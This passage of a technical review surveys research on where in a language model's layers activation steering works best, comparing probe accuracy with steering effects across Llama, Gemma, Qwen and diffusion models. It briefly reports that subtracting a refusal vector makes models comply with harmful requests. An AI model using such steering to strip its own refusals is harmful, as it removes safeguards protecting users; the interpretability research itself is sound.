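The layer-13 transfer test in Llama 2 suggests that late layers don't often steer well, even though many concepts remain readable there, so reading may not be a reliable guide to steering. Zou and colleagues also warn that a method that reads a concept well may not control it, and two of their experiments illustrate this.

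One experiment used several methods to find a direction for utility in the 13B model. Logistic regression found the direction that most accurately separated desirable situations from undesirable ones, but adding or subtracting it barely changed the text the model wrote. A difference in means did best overall across the tests. As with any probe, a direction's accuracy did not guarantee that later layers used it.

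The other experiment uses TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. These are the percentages of questions answered correctly with Llama 2 chat models:

| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own answers | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Answers read from the activations | 55.0 to 58.9 | 49.6 to 54.2 |
| The model's own answers, with reading vectors added | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| The model's own answers, with contrast vectors added | 47.9 | 54.0 |

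The 7B model's activations contain enough information to answer more than half of the questions, but adding the reading vectors improves its answers by only about three points. Contrast vectors work much better. Zou and colleagues compute them separately for each question by running it once with a request for a truthful answer and once with a request for an untruthful one. The comparison is imperfect because the vectors used for reading and for steering came from different data, but it still shows that reading can work much better than steering.

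These experiments don't show which layer is best for control, because the methods can change several layers together. Changing an early layer also alters the stream that later layers receive, so vectors prepared in advance for those later layers may have less effect. Zou and colleagues therefore apply the vector at the earliest chosen layer before computing the contrast vector for the next one.

They also fine-tune small add-on matrices in the model as an alternative to adding vectors. They specify one list of layers to modify and another where the activations should match a target. This allows for the possibility that the best layers to modify are not the ones where the concept should appear.

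### Two diffusion models with opposite results

Zou and colleagues compared reading with steering across methods, while *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) compares them across layers in diffusion language models, which don't write from left to right. Most start with masked text and fill in all the positions in parallel over many steps.

Two of the models Zhou and colleagues studied, MDLM and SEDD, have the same architecture and training data, with 12 layers and 124 million parameters each. They differ in the loss function, the quantity that training tries to minimise. Zhou and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise positive and negative film reviews at each layer. They then steered sentiment at three neighbouring layers at a time, using features from sparse autoencoders.

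The table gives the probes' accuracy and the steering swing, which is the difference in the percentage of positive texts between the strongest pushes in the two directions. Layers are numbered from 0.

| Layers | MDLM probe accuracy (%) | MDLM swing (points) | SEDD probe accuracy (%) | SEDD swing (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 7 | 82.7 to 84.0 | 74.2 | 78.6 to 81.3 | 38.8 |
| 7 to 9 | 84.0 to 84.7 | 70.3 | 81.3 to 82.1 | Not reported |
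| 8 to 10 | 84.0 to 84.7 | 62.1 | 81.8 to 82.4 | 90.8 |
| 9 to 11 | 84.0 to 84.4 | 59.8 | 81.8 to 83.2 | Not reported |

In MDLM, probes perform best at layer 8, but steering works best at layers 5 to 7 and gets weaker with depth. In SEDD, the later layers are better for both probing and steering.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the MDLM result to distance from the output, because a change made at an earlier layer passes through more layers, which can amplify it. But distance can't be the only factor, since SEDD has the same number of layers and shows the opposite pattern. They therefore conclude that the loss function determines where steering works.

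MDLM's probe accuracy is nearly flat across layers, and layer 7 is only 0.7 points below the peak, so the best layers for steering are also good layers for reading. Zhou and colleagues didn't test any group of layers before layer 5, so the true steering peak could be earlier. They also used the same range of coefficients for every group. Steering at the last three layers disturbed the model's fluency less than steering at layers 5 to 7, so the intervention may simply have been weaker at the later layers.

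The experiment takes each feature from the layer where it is added, so it doesn't separate extraction from injection either. Weak steering at layers 9 to 11 could still be due to worse features there.

Two larger models, LLaDA with 32 layers and Dream with 28, raise more serious doubts that the loss function is decisive. Zhou and colleagues class both with MDLM by loss function. If it were decisive, both models should also steer best at layers before those where probes do best.

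The best layers for probing and steering don't clearly differ in LLaDA or Dream. In LLaDA, sentiment probes peak at layer 23 with 98.1% accuracy, and steering has the strongest effect at layer 26, where probe accuracy is 98.0%. Zhou and colleagues call this a mild version of the MDLM pattern because the strongest individual features are at layer 14. But that gap runs in the opposite direction, since steering works best after the layer with the strongest features. In Dream, they found the best features for steering at layer 17 for sentiment and layer 23 for topic, which are also the layers where the probes peak.

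Of the three models with this kind of loss, only MDLM steers best at a layer before its probing peak. The evidence that the loss function matters comes mainly from one pair of small models. LLaDA also goes against the paper's broader conclusion that middle layers are best for models trained this way, since it steers best at layer 26, more than four-fifths of the way through the network.

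## Do abstract concepts form in the middle of the network?

One explanation for why steering works best in the middle layers is that abstract concepts take several layers to form. On this account, the first layers join pieces of words and process syntax. A behaviour such as sycophancy has no usable direction until later layers have combined those words into meaning.

The explanation assumes that language models represent abstract concepts internally and that these representations affect what the models write. There is some evidence for both assumptions. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) describes an Anthropic study that reported 171 representations of emotion concepts, such as frustration and desperation, in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and found that they influence its output. Such representations can explain why steering works best in the middle layers only if they form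 there.

If the explanation is correct, steering with a vector taken from the same layer it is added to should fail in the earliest layers and start to work at about the depth where the concept becomes readable. Early layers should be a bad source of vectors, but vectors from later layers may still work when added there. This fits the finding by Panickssery and colleagues that their layer-13 vectors also work at earlier layers. The explanation also fits the early peak of the wedding vector, since that topic has its own token.

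This explanation would lead us to expect steering to weaken in late layers only if the concept fades there, perhaps because the last layers overwrite it with information about the next token. Researchers can test this by checking whether probes can no longer detect the concept at the depth where steering stops working.

### A sudden split at layer 10

Panickssery and colleagues looked for the depth at which Llama 2 starts to separate answers that show a behaviour from answers that don't. They took the activations at the answer letter for each question and used principal component analysis to find the two directions along which these activations vary most. They plotted the activations along those directions for different layers.

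The answers always cluster by letter, A or B, because the letters are different tokens. In the refusal data for the 7B chat model, this is the only grouping visible at layer 9. At layer 10, the answers that refuse also separate from the answers that comply. The other behaviours show similar splits about a third of the way through the model.

This timing fits the explanation well. The concept seems to appear at layer 10, a relative depth of 0.31, shortly before steering becomes most effective around layer 13.

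However, the plots show only the directions with the most variation. Refusal could already have a weaker direction of its own at layer 9, which a trained probe would find.

The format of the questions could also cause the delay. The letter A means nothing by itself, so attention has to retrieve the text of option A before that position can hold any information about refusal. Layer 10 may be where the model finishes this lookup rather than where it forms a concept of refusing. Plotting the activations at the last word of each written-out option would help distinguish these possibilities.

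Another clue is that the vectors' directions change more slowly across layers in the second half of the model. Panickssery and colleagues measured this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They suggest that the representation settles once the model has extracted the information needed to represent an abstract concept.

The arithmetic of the residual stream shows what settling involves, because the difference-in-means vectors from consecutive layers are related like this:

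v(ℓ) = v(ℓ−1) + average difference in the outputs of layer ℓ

Two consecutive vectors can point in nearly the same direction only if the new term is small or lies along the existing vector. The layers in the second half therefore turn the vector only slightly. Cosine similarity ignores length, however, so the vector could still shrink relative to the stream.

The layers before halfway also stand out in a comparison of two versions of Llama 2. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the chat model is the base model after further training to follow instructions and behave safely. Panickssery and colleagues computed vectors in both versions of the 7B model. The two sets become less alike with depth, except for a peak in similarity between layers 7 and 15. Vectors from the base model also steer the chat model, especially between layers 10 and 15.

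The directions for these behaviours therefore seem to exist before the further training, and to change least during it in those layers. The steering result is weaker evidence for this than the similarity is, because the chat model's own vectors also work best around layer 13, and any reasonably good vector would probably show the same peak.

### A phase that belongs to no single language

If the middle layers represent meanings rather than words, it shouldn't matter much which language the words are in. Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, tested this by applying the logit lens to Llama 2. A typical prompt contained four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur" (flower), for the model to translate.

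They chose 139 Chinese words that are single tokens and have single-token English equivalents, so they could measure the probability of the correct Chinese word and its English equivalent at every layer.

In the first half of the model, neither the English word nor the Chinese word has noticeable probability. Around the middle, the English word's probability rises sharply, even though the task is to translate French into Chinese. The Chinese word overtakes it only near the end. The same pattern appears in the 7B, 13B and 70B models, and also when the prompt asks the model to fill in a missing word in a Chinese sentence.

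For the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues also tracked entropy and token energy. Entropy measures how evenly the lens's predictions spread probability over the vocabulary. With 32,000 tokens, it ranges from 0 bits when one token is certain to about 15 bits when all are equally likely. Token energy measures how closely the stream lines up with the token vectors in the unembedding, compared with how closely those vectors line up with one another. When token energy is low, much of the stream has no immediate effect on the next token's score.

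| Layers (of 80) | Relative depth | Entropy | Token energy | Favoured language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 | Up to 0.50 | About 14 bits | About 20% | None |
| 41 to 70 | 0.51 to 0.88 | 1 to 2 bits | About 20% | English |
| 71 to 80 | 0.89 to 1.00 | Low | Rises from 20% to 30% | Chinese |

Wendler and colleagues interpret these phases as an input space, a concept space and an output space. They think the middle phase represents the concept of a flower, which in their view lies closer to the English word than to the Chinese one because English makes up about 90% of the training text. They don't conclude that Llama 2 translates everything into English first.

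Similarly, in multilingual models, the correlation between representations of different languages grows until about three-quarters of the way through the network and then declines, according to earlier work summarized in *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025).

These results support the order that the explanation requires, with words first, then concepts, then words again. But the concept phase starts too late to match the steering results. It begins just past halfway through the network, where steering in the sweeps by Panickssery and colleagues is already past its peak and their layer-13 vectors are losing much of their effect.

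The logit lens probably detects concepts after they form. It picks up only the part of the residual stream that lines up with tokens, as Wendler and colleagues acknowledge. Llama 2 7B could represent refusal at layer 10 in directions that don't affect the unembedding's output. In that case, the choice of what to write next would start around halfway through the network, and steering would work best shortly before it.

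This reading is tentative, because translating a single noun may take a different number of layers than deciding whether to accept correction.

### More variety between texts, less within them

The evidence so far comes from particular behaviours and words. Two other studies looked for a distinctive middle phase in the overall geometry of the activations.

*Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers* (Cheng, Doimo and colleagues, 2024) measured intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent features needed to describe a set of points locally. A crumpled sheet of paper takes up three dimensions, but two coordinates can locate any point on it, so its intrinsic dimension is 2.

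They estimated this number from the distances between neighbouring points. If points are spread evenly over a d-dimensional surface, the number within distance r of any one of them grows as r^d, so the 2k-th nearest neighbour is about 2^(1/d) times as far away as the k-th. That ratio is 1.41 in two dimensions but only 1.07 in ten.

Cheng and colleagues studied five models with 32 layers and about 7 billion parameters each. They fed each model batches of 10,000 text fragments, each 20 tokens long, and recorded the stream at the last token. The stream has 4,096 dimensions in these models, but its intrinsic dimension is only on the order of ten.

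In Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-7B, the intrinsic dimension has a peak that starts at about layer 6 or 7 and is mostly over by layer 20 (relative depths of about 0.2 to 0.6). In OPT-6.7B, the peak lasts from about layer 17 to layer 23. Untrained models have no peak, and shuffling the words of the text largely removes it in trained models, so it must depend on what the models have learned about language.

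The texts that are closest to each other also change at the peak. Texts that are nearest neighbours in these layers are often far apart at the input, but they tend to be neighbours in other models' peak layers too. We'd expect this if different models form similar abstract representations of the same texts.

Probes help show what those descriptions contain. As the intrinsic dimension rises, probes get worse at recovering a sentence's length or exact words, but they reach or approach their best accuracy at detecting scrambled word order, words that make a sentence incoherent, and events in an implausible order. The accuracy of classifiers for film review sentiment and toxic comments also levels off within the peak.

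After the peak, accuracy on these syntactic and semantic tasks mostly stays high. Information about specific words partly returns, probably because the model is preparing to output words.

Cheng and colleagues also found that models whose peak starts earlier tend to predict text better. The rank correlation between the start of the peak and the average prediction error was 0.65 across combinations of five models and three text collections. They suggest that a model that analyzes the text earlier has more layers left to refine its prediction.

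For most of the models, the peak includes the relative depth at which Llama 2 steers best. But the peak covers roughly 13 of the 32 layers, so this is a weak test. OPT allows a better one. If steering works only after abstract concepts form, OPT's own vectors should start to work about ten layers later than those of the other four models. A layer sweep in OPT and Mistral, with the same behaviours and method, would test this.

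*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) measured how useful each layer's activations are as a summary of a text. It used the activations as embeddings in 32 tasks of classifying, grouping and ranking texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final layer. The gain averaged between 2% and 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

They also measured how varied the activations are within a single text. Their calculation finds the main directions in which the activations of its tokens lie and the share pᵢ of the total that each direction carries. It then combines the shares into an entropy:

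S = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

With base-2 logarithms, eight directions with equal shares give an S of 3 bits. If one direction carries 93% of the total and seven others carry 1% each, S is 0.56 bits. In Pythia models, S dips sharply in the middle layers. The dip grows during training and is deeper in larger models.

Cheng and colleagues found more dimensions in the middle of the network when they compared the last tokens of thousands of different texts, while Skean and colleagues found greater compression there when they compared the tokens within one text. Both results could hold if all the tokens in a text come to share the same broad context and the contexts of different texts come to differ in more ways.

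Skean and colleagues attribute the compression to training on next-token prediction. Their evidence is an image model that learned to predict the next patch of a picture. It shows similar compression and performs best at its intermediate layers, whereas four image models trained in other ways keep improving up to the last layer. But BERT, a language model that learned to fill in masked words, shows little compression, and its intermediate layers still beat its last one. Compression therefore can't be the only reason middle layers summarise text well.

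These tasks are also an imperfect guide to whether a concept is still present. Grouping and ranking texts usually depends on the distances between whole vectors, so a late layer that still contains the concept can do badly because it also contains a lot of other information, such as details of the next token. A trained classifier can ignore that other information, which may be why the sentiment and toxicity classifiers stay accurate in late layers.

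### Still readable, but harder to steer

None of these representation studies steered a model. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared reading and steering at the same ten depths in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, which have 32 layers each, and Gemma-3-12B-it, which has 48.

For truthfulness, they used questions from TruthfulQA followed by true or false answers. The steering score measures how much steering changed the gap between the log-probability of the correct answer and that of the most likely wrong answer. For sentiment, they used Yelp reviews. To measure steering, they gave the model the start of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was" and recorded the change in the log-odds of eight positive words against eight negative ones.

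They tested a whole range of directions at each layer:

w(λ) ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

Δμ is the difference in means, Σ describes how much the activations vary among examples of the same class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is very large, w is the difference in means. A smaller λ turns w away from directions in which examples of the same class vary a lot, which can help it separate the classes.

The tables give the probe score of the best direction in this range. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The steering columns use the difference in means, scaled to 10% of the stream's length at every layer, or 1% in Gemma, whose stream is much longer. Layers are counted from 0.

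Truthfulness:

| Relative depth | Probe, Llama | Probe, Qwen | Probe, Gemma | Steering, Llama | Steering, Qwen | Steering, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.82 | −0.02 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| 0.31 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| 0.44 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
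| 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.03 |

Sentiment:

| Relative depth | Probe, Llama | Probe, Qwen | Probe, Gemma | Steering, Llama | Steering, Qwen | Steering, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
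| 0.25 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| 0.31 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 0.44 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.11 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 1.07 | 1.05 | 0.93 |
| 0.75 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 0.63 |
| 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 1.14 | 1.36 | 0.56 |

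The early layers behave roughly as the explanation predicts. Steering does almost nothing one-eighth of the way through the network but works in all three models by three-eighths. The probes improve by 0.06 to 0.14 over the same layers.

But the probes are already accurate in early layers. At layer 4, Llama's probe ranks a true answer above a false one 89% of the time, yet adding the difference in means moves the model slightly towards wrong answers. Other directions do little better. When Sadeghi and Becker picked the best steering direction on one part of the test questions and measured its effect on the rest, the effect in Llama was 0.04 at layer 4 and 0.41 at layer 10.

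The early probes may be detecting words rather than concepts, so their success doesn't rule out that concepts form in the middle layers. A review that contains "terrible" is easy to classify before the model has combined its words into an opinion, and true and false answers may also differ in wording. But if the probes are detecting words, their accuracy is a poor guide to when a concept forms. Without another measure, saying that a concept has formed may mean little more than that steering has started to work.

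Probe accuracy also levels off before the steering effect does. In Llama, the sentiment probe scores 0.98 at both layer 12 (0.38 of the depth) and layer 16 (0.50), while the steering effect more than doubles. Something other than how accurately a probe can read sentiment must make layer 16 better for steering it. Concept formation can therefore explain a minimum depth for steering more easily than the exact position of the peak.

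The late layers are a bigger problem for the explanation, because from three-eighths of the depth upward, no probe's score varies by more than 0.04 within any one model. This includes probes for a third concept, whether the model can answer a factual question correctly, which Sadeghi and Becker measured at every depth but did not steer in this sweep.

Truthfulness steering loses nearly all its effect over the same layers. In Llama, the effect falls from 0.46 at layer 10 to 0.01 at layer 28, while the probe's score barely changes, from 0.95 to 0.94. The probe can still detect the concept at layer 28, so the concept's formation can explain why steering starts to work but not why it stops working.

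Sentiment is about as readable as truthfulness in the late layers, but steering sentiment there remains effective. The effect stays roughly level in Llama from the halfway point on, keeps growing in Qwen, and falls by about 40% from its peak in Gemma. If a loss of readable information caused the late decline in steering, the effect should change similarly for truthfulness and sentiment.

One objection is that the probe and steering columns use different directions. The difference in means can be a bad probe even where it steers well. In Gemma, at a relative depth of 0.44, it scores only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment. The difference in means from late layers might therefore no longer capture truthfulness, even though another direction still does.

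Choosing a better direction at each layer doesn't restore the effect, however. These are the truthfulness results with the direction chosen on one part of the test questions and measured on the rest:

| Model | Largest effect in the sweep | Effect at 0.88 of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Qwen | 0.65 | 0.19 |
| Gemma | 0.59 | −0.03 |

The truthfulness vector still affected Llama's predictions at layer 28, even though it barely changed the model's preference for true answers there. Sadeghi and Becker measured how far the vector shifted Llama's next-token predictions on unrelated sentences. The shift was small at every layer, but it was about 15 times as large at layer 28 as at layer 4.

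## Why does steering weaken in late layers?

Steering is usually thought to weaken in late layers for two reasons. By then the model has almost settled on its next token, so steering no longer changes the choice. Few layers also remain after a late injection, and the model may need more than that to turn an abstract direction, such as one towards refusal, into particular words. Fading information can't explain the weakening, because concepts are still readable in the late layers.

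Researchers often act on this reasoning without testing it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), for example, chose layer 40 so that its vector would have "half the network ahead of it to act on".

If steering weakens because the model has already committed to an output, no vector should steer well in the late layers. But if the cause is that too few layers remain to process the vector, a late vector could still work, provided it already has the form that the layers it skipped would have given it.

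### Counting the paths to the output

The steering equation has a term for the changes a vector causes in the outputs of later layers. Layer k's contribution to this term depends on the Jacobian of its block, J(k), the matrix that converts a small change in the block's input into the resulting change in its output. If the stream enters layer k shifted by a small amount δ, the block's output shifts by about J(k)δ. The layer adds that output to the stream, so the stream leaves shifted by about δ + J(k)δ, or (I + J(k))δ, where I is the identity matrix.

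Repeating this for every layer after the injection gives the change in the token scores:

change in scores ≈ W (I + J(L)) ⋯ (I + J(ℓ+2)) (I + J(ℓ+1)) αv

Here W is the unembedding, including the final rescaling. The formula is accurate only for small changes to the residual stream, because the Jacobians change as the stream does, and steering vectors are often large. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025) uses a Jacobian in a related way, to break down how Llama 3.2 3B predicts the next token.

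If the vector enters after layer 30 of 32, multiplying out the brackets gives four terms:

W αv + W J(31) αv + W J(32) αv + W J(32) J(31) αv

The first term is the direct path, which carries the vector unchanged to the unembedding. The other terms are paths through one or both of the remaining blocks. With n blocks remaining, there are 2ⁿ paths, since a path can either pass through each block or go around it.

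| Blocks on the path | Paths after layer 13 | Paths after layer 30 |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct) | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 19 | 2 |
| 2 | 171 | 1 |
| 3 | 969 | 0 |
| 4 or more | 523,128 | 0 |
| Total | 524,288 | 4 |

Counting the attention and feed-forward parts of each layer separately raises the totals to about 275 billion and 16.

These path counts don't measure the strength of the effect. Suppose, as an invented example, that each block adds back a tenth of the push it receives, in the same direction. A push after layer 30 then grows by a factor of 1.1², or 1.21, and a push after layer 13 by 1.1¹⁹, or 6.1. Paths through three blocks or fewer supply 5.6 of that 6.1, so the half a million longer paths together add only about 0.5. If each block instead removes a tenth of the push, 81% of it survives from layer 30 but only 14% from layer 13. Having more layers left therefore compounds whatever the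 blocks do to the push, whether they amplify it or shrink it.

The direct path raises the same tokens whatever the question is. Only paths through blocks can combine the vector with the content of the text, because the blocks' Jacobians depend on the input.

In a multiple-choice test where the sycophantic answer is A for half of the questions and B for the other half, a constant preference for A helps in one half and hurts in the other. A vector added after the last layer must therefore fail on average, even if the model is far from settled on an answer. The same reasoning may explain why Sadeghi and Becker could still steer sentiment in late layers but not truthfulness. Words like "great" are positive in almost any review, whereas the true answer changes with the question.

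### How a push reaches later words

The formula so far covers only a single token position. A change at one position can reach later positions in the text by only two routes.

One way a steering vector can affect later tokens is through attention, which uses the residual stream at earlier positions. In a 32-layer model, a vector added at the tenth token after layer 13 can affect the eleventh token through attention in layers 14 to 32. If the vector is added after layer 30, only two layers of attention remain, and after layer 32 there are none.

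The other route is through the generated text. If the push changes which token the model produces, that token becomes part of the input and passes through every layer, so even a last-layer vector can influence a long answer.

In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, for example, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a vector for the last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rewarding correct answers to maths problems. The vector mainly made answers begin with the word "To". Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three-quarters of the vector's gain.

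Steering in late layers can affect later tokens through the tokens the model has already generated. A sweep that scores only the probability of one answer letter misses this effect because the test ends before any generated tokens are fed back into the model, so it may underrate late layers compared with a test on longer answers. Most experimenters also add the vector at every token of the answer, so later positions are steered directly and depend less on attention to carry the effect forward.

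### What the second half of the network does

The best-known evidence for commitment comes from *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, 2024), which deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models, then compared the new predictions with the originals. The altered models kept 72% to 95% of the original prediction accuracy, except that deleting or swapping the first layer ruined the predictions in every model. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but not in GPT-2.

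Lad and colleagues use these results and several others to propose four stages of processing. The earliest layers join tokens into words and names. The next layers build features of the text, such as its sentiment. From about halfway, the model converts these features into candidates for the next token. The last few layers remove features that would add noise to the prediction.

Their evidence for a change at the halfway point comes from the logit lens and from individual neurons. In the first half, the lens's predictions hardly get closer to the model's final prediction. Around the midpoint, "prediction neurons" start to appear. These are feed-forward neurons that strongly raise the scores of particular tokens, and their number peaks at about 85% of the model's depth. In the last few layers, neurons that lower the scores of particular tokens outnumber prediction neurons.

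Lad and colleagues note that earlier experiments in steering sentiment and truth worked best in the feature-building layers, before the conversion to tokens begins. The commitment explanation predicts this, but so does the remaining-depth explanation, because a vector added during the conversion misses the part that has already happened.

The stages are also a poor guide to how firmly a model has settled on a token. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between stages are fuzzy, and their measurements average over many kinds of token. The logit lens shows which token ranks highest at a given depth, but not how hard it would be to make another token rank highest. Sadeghi and Becker's truthfulness vector still shifted Llama's next-token predictions late in the network, although it did not favour true answers there.

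*SHARP* (2025), a more recent study of model compression, suggests that it matters which layers remain, not just how many. Its method saves memory by replacing some feed-forward layers with adapted copies of nearby ones. Performance held up well when the replaced layers were late, but layers 5 to 15 were crucial. If steering depends on the same layers, an injection after layer 15 loses more of its effect than the number of missed layers would suggest. This is only a guess, because the study measured ordinary performance and did not test steering.

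### How later layers respond to the vector

If steering at a middle layer depends on the later blocks, blocking the vector's paths through them should weaken its effect. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha tested this in *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026), using refusal vectors in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. Subtracting the vector makes these models comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes them refuse harmless ones.

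An attention head's pattern determines how much weight each earlier token gets, and its values determine what information the head brings over from those tokens. At each step, the researchers ran the model without steering and saved either the patterns or the values. They then ran it with steering but replaced the patterns or values with the saved ones, so that the steering vector could not affect them. In other runs, they removed the vector from the inputs to the values or to the feed-forward parts, which blocks its direct effect on them but not its indirect effects.

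| What the vector could not affect | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Attention patterns | 9% |
| Attention values | 64% |
| Attention values, direct effect only | 47% |
| Feed-forward parts, direct effect only | 45% |

The steering vector works mostly by changing what the attention heads and feed-forward layers add to the residual stream. Steering depends little on changing which tokens the model attends to. The direct path to the unembedding was intact in all of these runs, so that path alone can't account for most of the effect.

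Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha also show how blocks turn a vector into words. They trained some vectors by gradient descent instead of taking a difference in means. Applying the unembedding directly to one such vector in Gemma gives meaningless tokens. But first multiplying it by the weights of a head in layer 16 gives tokens like "prohibition" and "forbidding", and other heads in layers 15 to 23 produce words such as "never" and "honesty". If this vector were added after the last layer, there would be no heads left to convert it into these words.

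The choice of layer seems to matter more to this process than the exact vector. In Gemma and Llama, vectors from three methods, all added at the same layer, had low cosine similarities (0.10 to 0.42) but worked through largely the same connections. About a tenth of the connections after the injection were enough to recover 85% of the effect.

This is good evidence that a vector added at the best layer depends on later blocks. But the experiments covered only that layer, which was layer 15 of 26 in Gemma. A vector added late might not need those blocks, so the results can't show that late steering fails because it skips them.

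The model's response to an injection can also be spread over a wide range of layers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how a model detects that someone has injected a concept into its activations. The injection comes just before layer 38, and the components that contribute most to detection include the feed-forward parts of layers 38 and 45 and the attention parts of layers 39 and 61. An injection at layer 50 would come after all of these except the one in layer 61. However, the paper studies whether the model reports the injection, and a change in the model's tone or opinions may depend on other layers.

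*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, a tool that may help explain why intermediate layers have such wide influence. The lens measures how much an activation affects the model's eventual output, averaged over many contexts (MindBlog, *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?*, 2026). This measure is close to the product of Jacobians above.

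*Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) reports that the representations the lens identifies lie in a band of intermediate layers. In Anthropic's example, once "France" is active there, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. Steering in that band could therefore affect many later computations at once. Anthropic also says that the model doesn't use these representations for most of what it does, including producing fluent and grammatical text. They may therefore matter for only some steering targets.

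### Analogy steering in 14 models

The explanation also suggests that steering works best after the concept has formed but before the model starts turning it into words. *From Geometry to Behavior* (Xu, 2026) reports a pattern of this kind for vectors that make models explain things by analogy.

Xu took 1,000 topics from online question-and-answer forums, such as how bar codes work. For 600 of them, Xu paired a prompt for a literal explanation with a prompt for an analogy. The steering vector at each layer was the difference in mean activation between the two kinds of prompt, measured at the last token. Xu used another 100 topics to choose the layer and the remaining 300 to test the result.

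The study covers seven base models and their instruction-tuned versions. Xu steered each layer of every model in turn. Another language model graded the answers from 1 to 5 on the quality of the analogy, fluency and whether they addressed the question. Each layer's score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which stays low if any one of them is low.

Separately, Xu measured the cosine similarity between the vectors of neighbouring layers. In each model the direction changes quickly at first and later settles. Xu writes that the best layers fall near this transition, where the model has computed the idea of an analogy but not yet committed itself to particular words. These are the results for the instruction-tuned models, with relative depths in brackets:

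| Model | Layers | Best layer | Layer where the direction settles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 26 | 9 (0.35) | 20 (0.77) | 11 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 42 | 18 (0.43) | 28 (0.67) | 10 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 46 | 16 (0.35) | 24 (0.52) | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 11 (0.34) | 19 (0.59) | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 18 (0.64) | 24 (0.86) | 6 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 48 | 24 (0.50) | 32 (0.67) | 8 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 64 | 25 (0.39) | 46 (0.72) | 21 |

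The best layer comes before the transition in every case, and this also holds for the seven base models. But the two are 6 to 21 layers apart, or 17% to 42% of the network, which is too far to call "near".

Xu chose the layers from the sweep and says the settling pattern played no part in the choice. Xu therefore observed the pattern alongside the results but did not test it as a rule for choosing layers. One appendix does describe the transition as the best place to steer, at layer 29 for Gemma-2-9B and layer 24 for Llama, whereas the sweep had led to layers 18 and 11. The appendix compares layers by counting words typical of analogies. For Gemma, it covers only layers 28 to 41, and steering at layer 29 produces three such words, compared with two at the neighbouring layers.

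Even a close match wouldn't show whether steering weakens because the model has already committed or because few layers remain. Once a direction has settled, later blocks no longer rotate it, which could mean that the model has moved on to choosing words or that little useful processing is left. Xu also took a new vector from each layer, so a poor result in late layers could be due to the vector rather than the layer where it was added.

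Results from the three Gemma base models are weak evidence that having layers left after the steered one isn't enough by itself for steering to work. These models have as many layers as their instruction-tuned versions, but steering had little effect at any layer. Xu thinks instruction tuning connects the analogy direction to behaviour. However, the base models are also bad at following instructions, which keeps their scores low with or without steering.

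Other studies that settled on middle layers also don't show whether commitment or remaining depth is the better explanation. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (Popp, Liu and colleagues, 2026) steers Qwen3-4B towards an author's writing style at layers 18 to 20 of 36, which fits both explanations equally well. So does the result from Panickssery and colleagues, who applied their layer-13 vectors at other layers of Llama 2 and saw the effect drop around layer 17.

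### Can the right vector still steer late?

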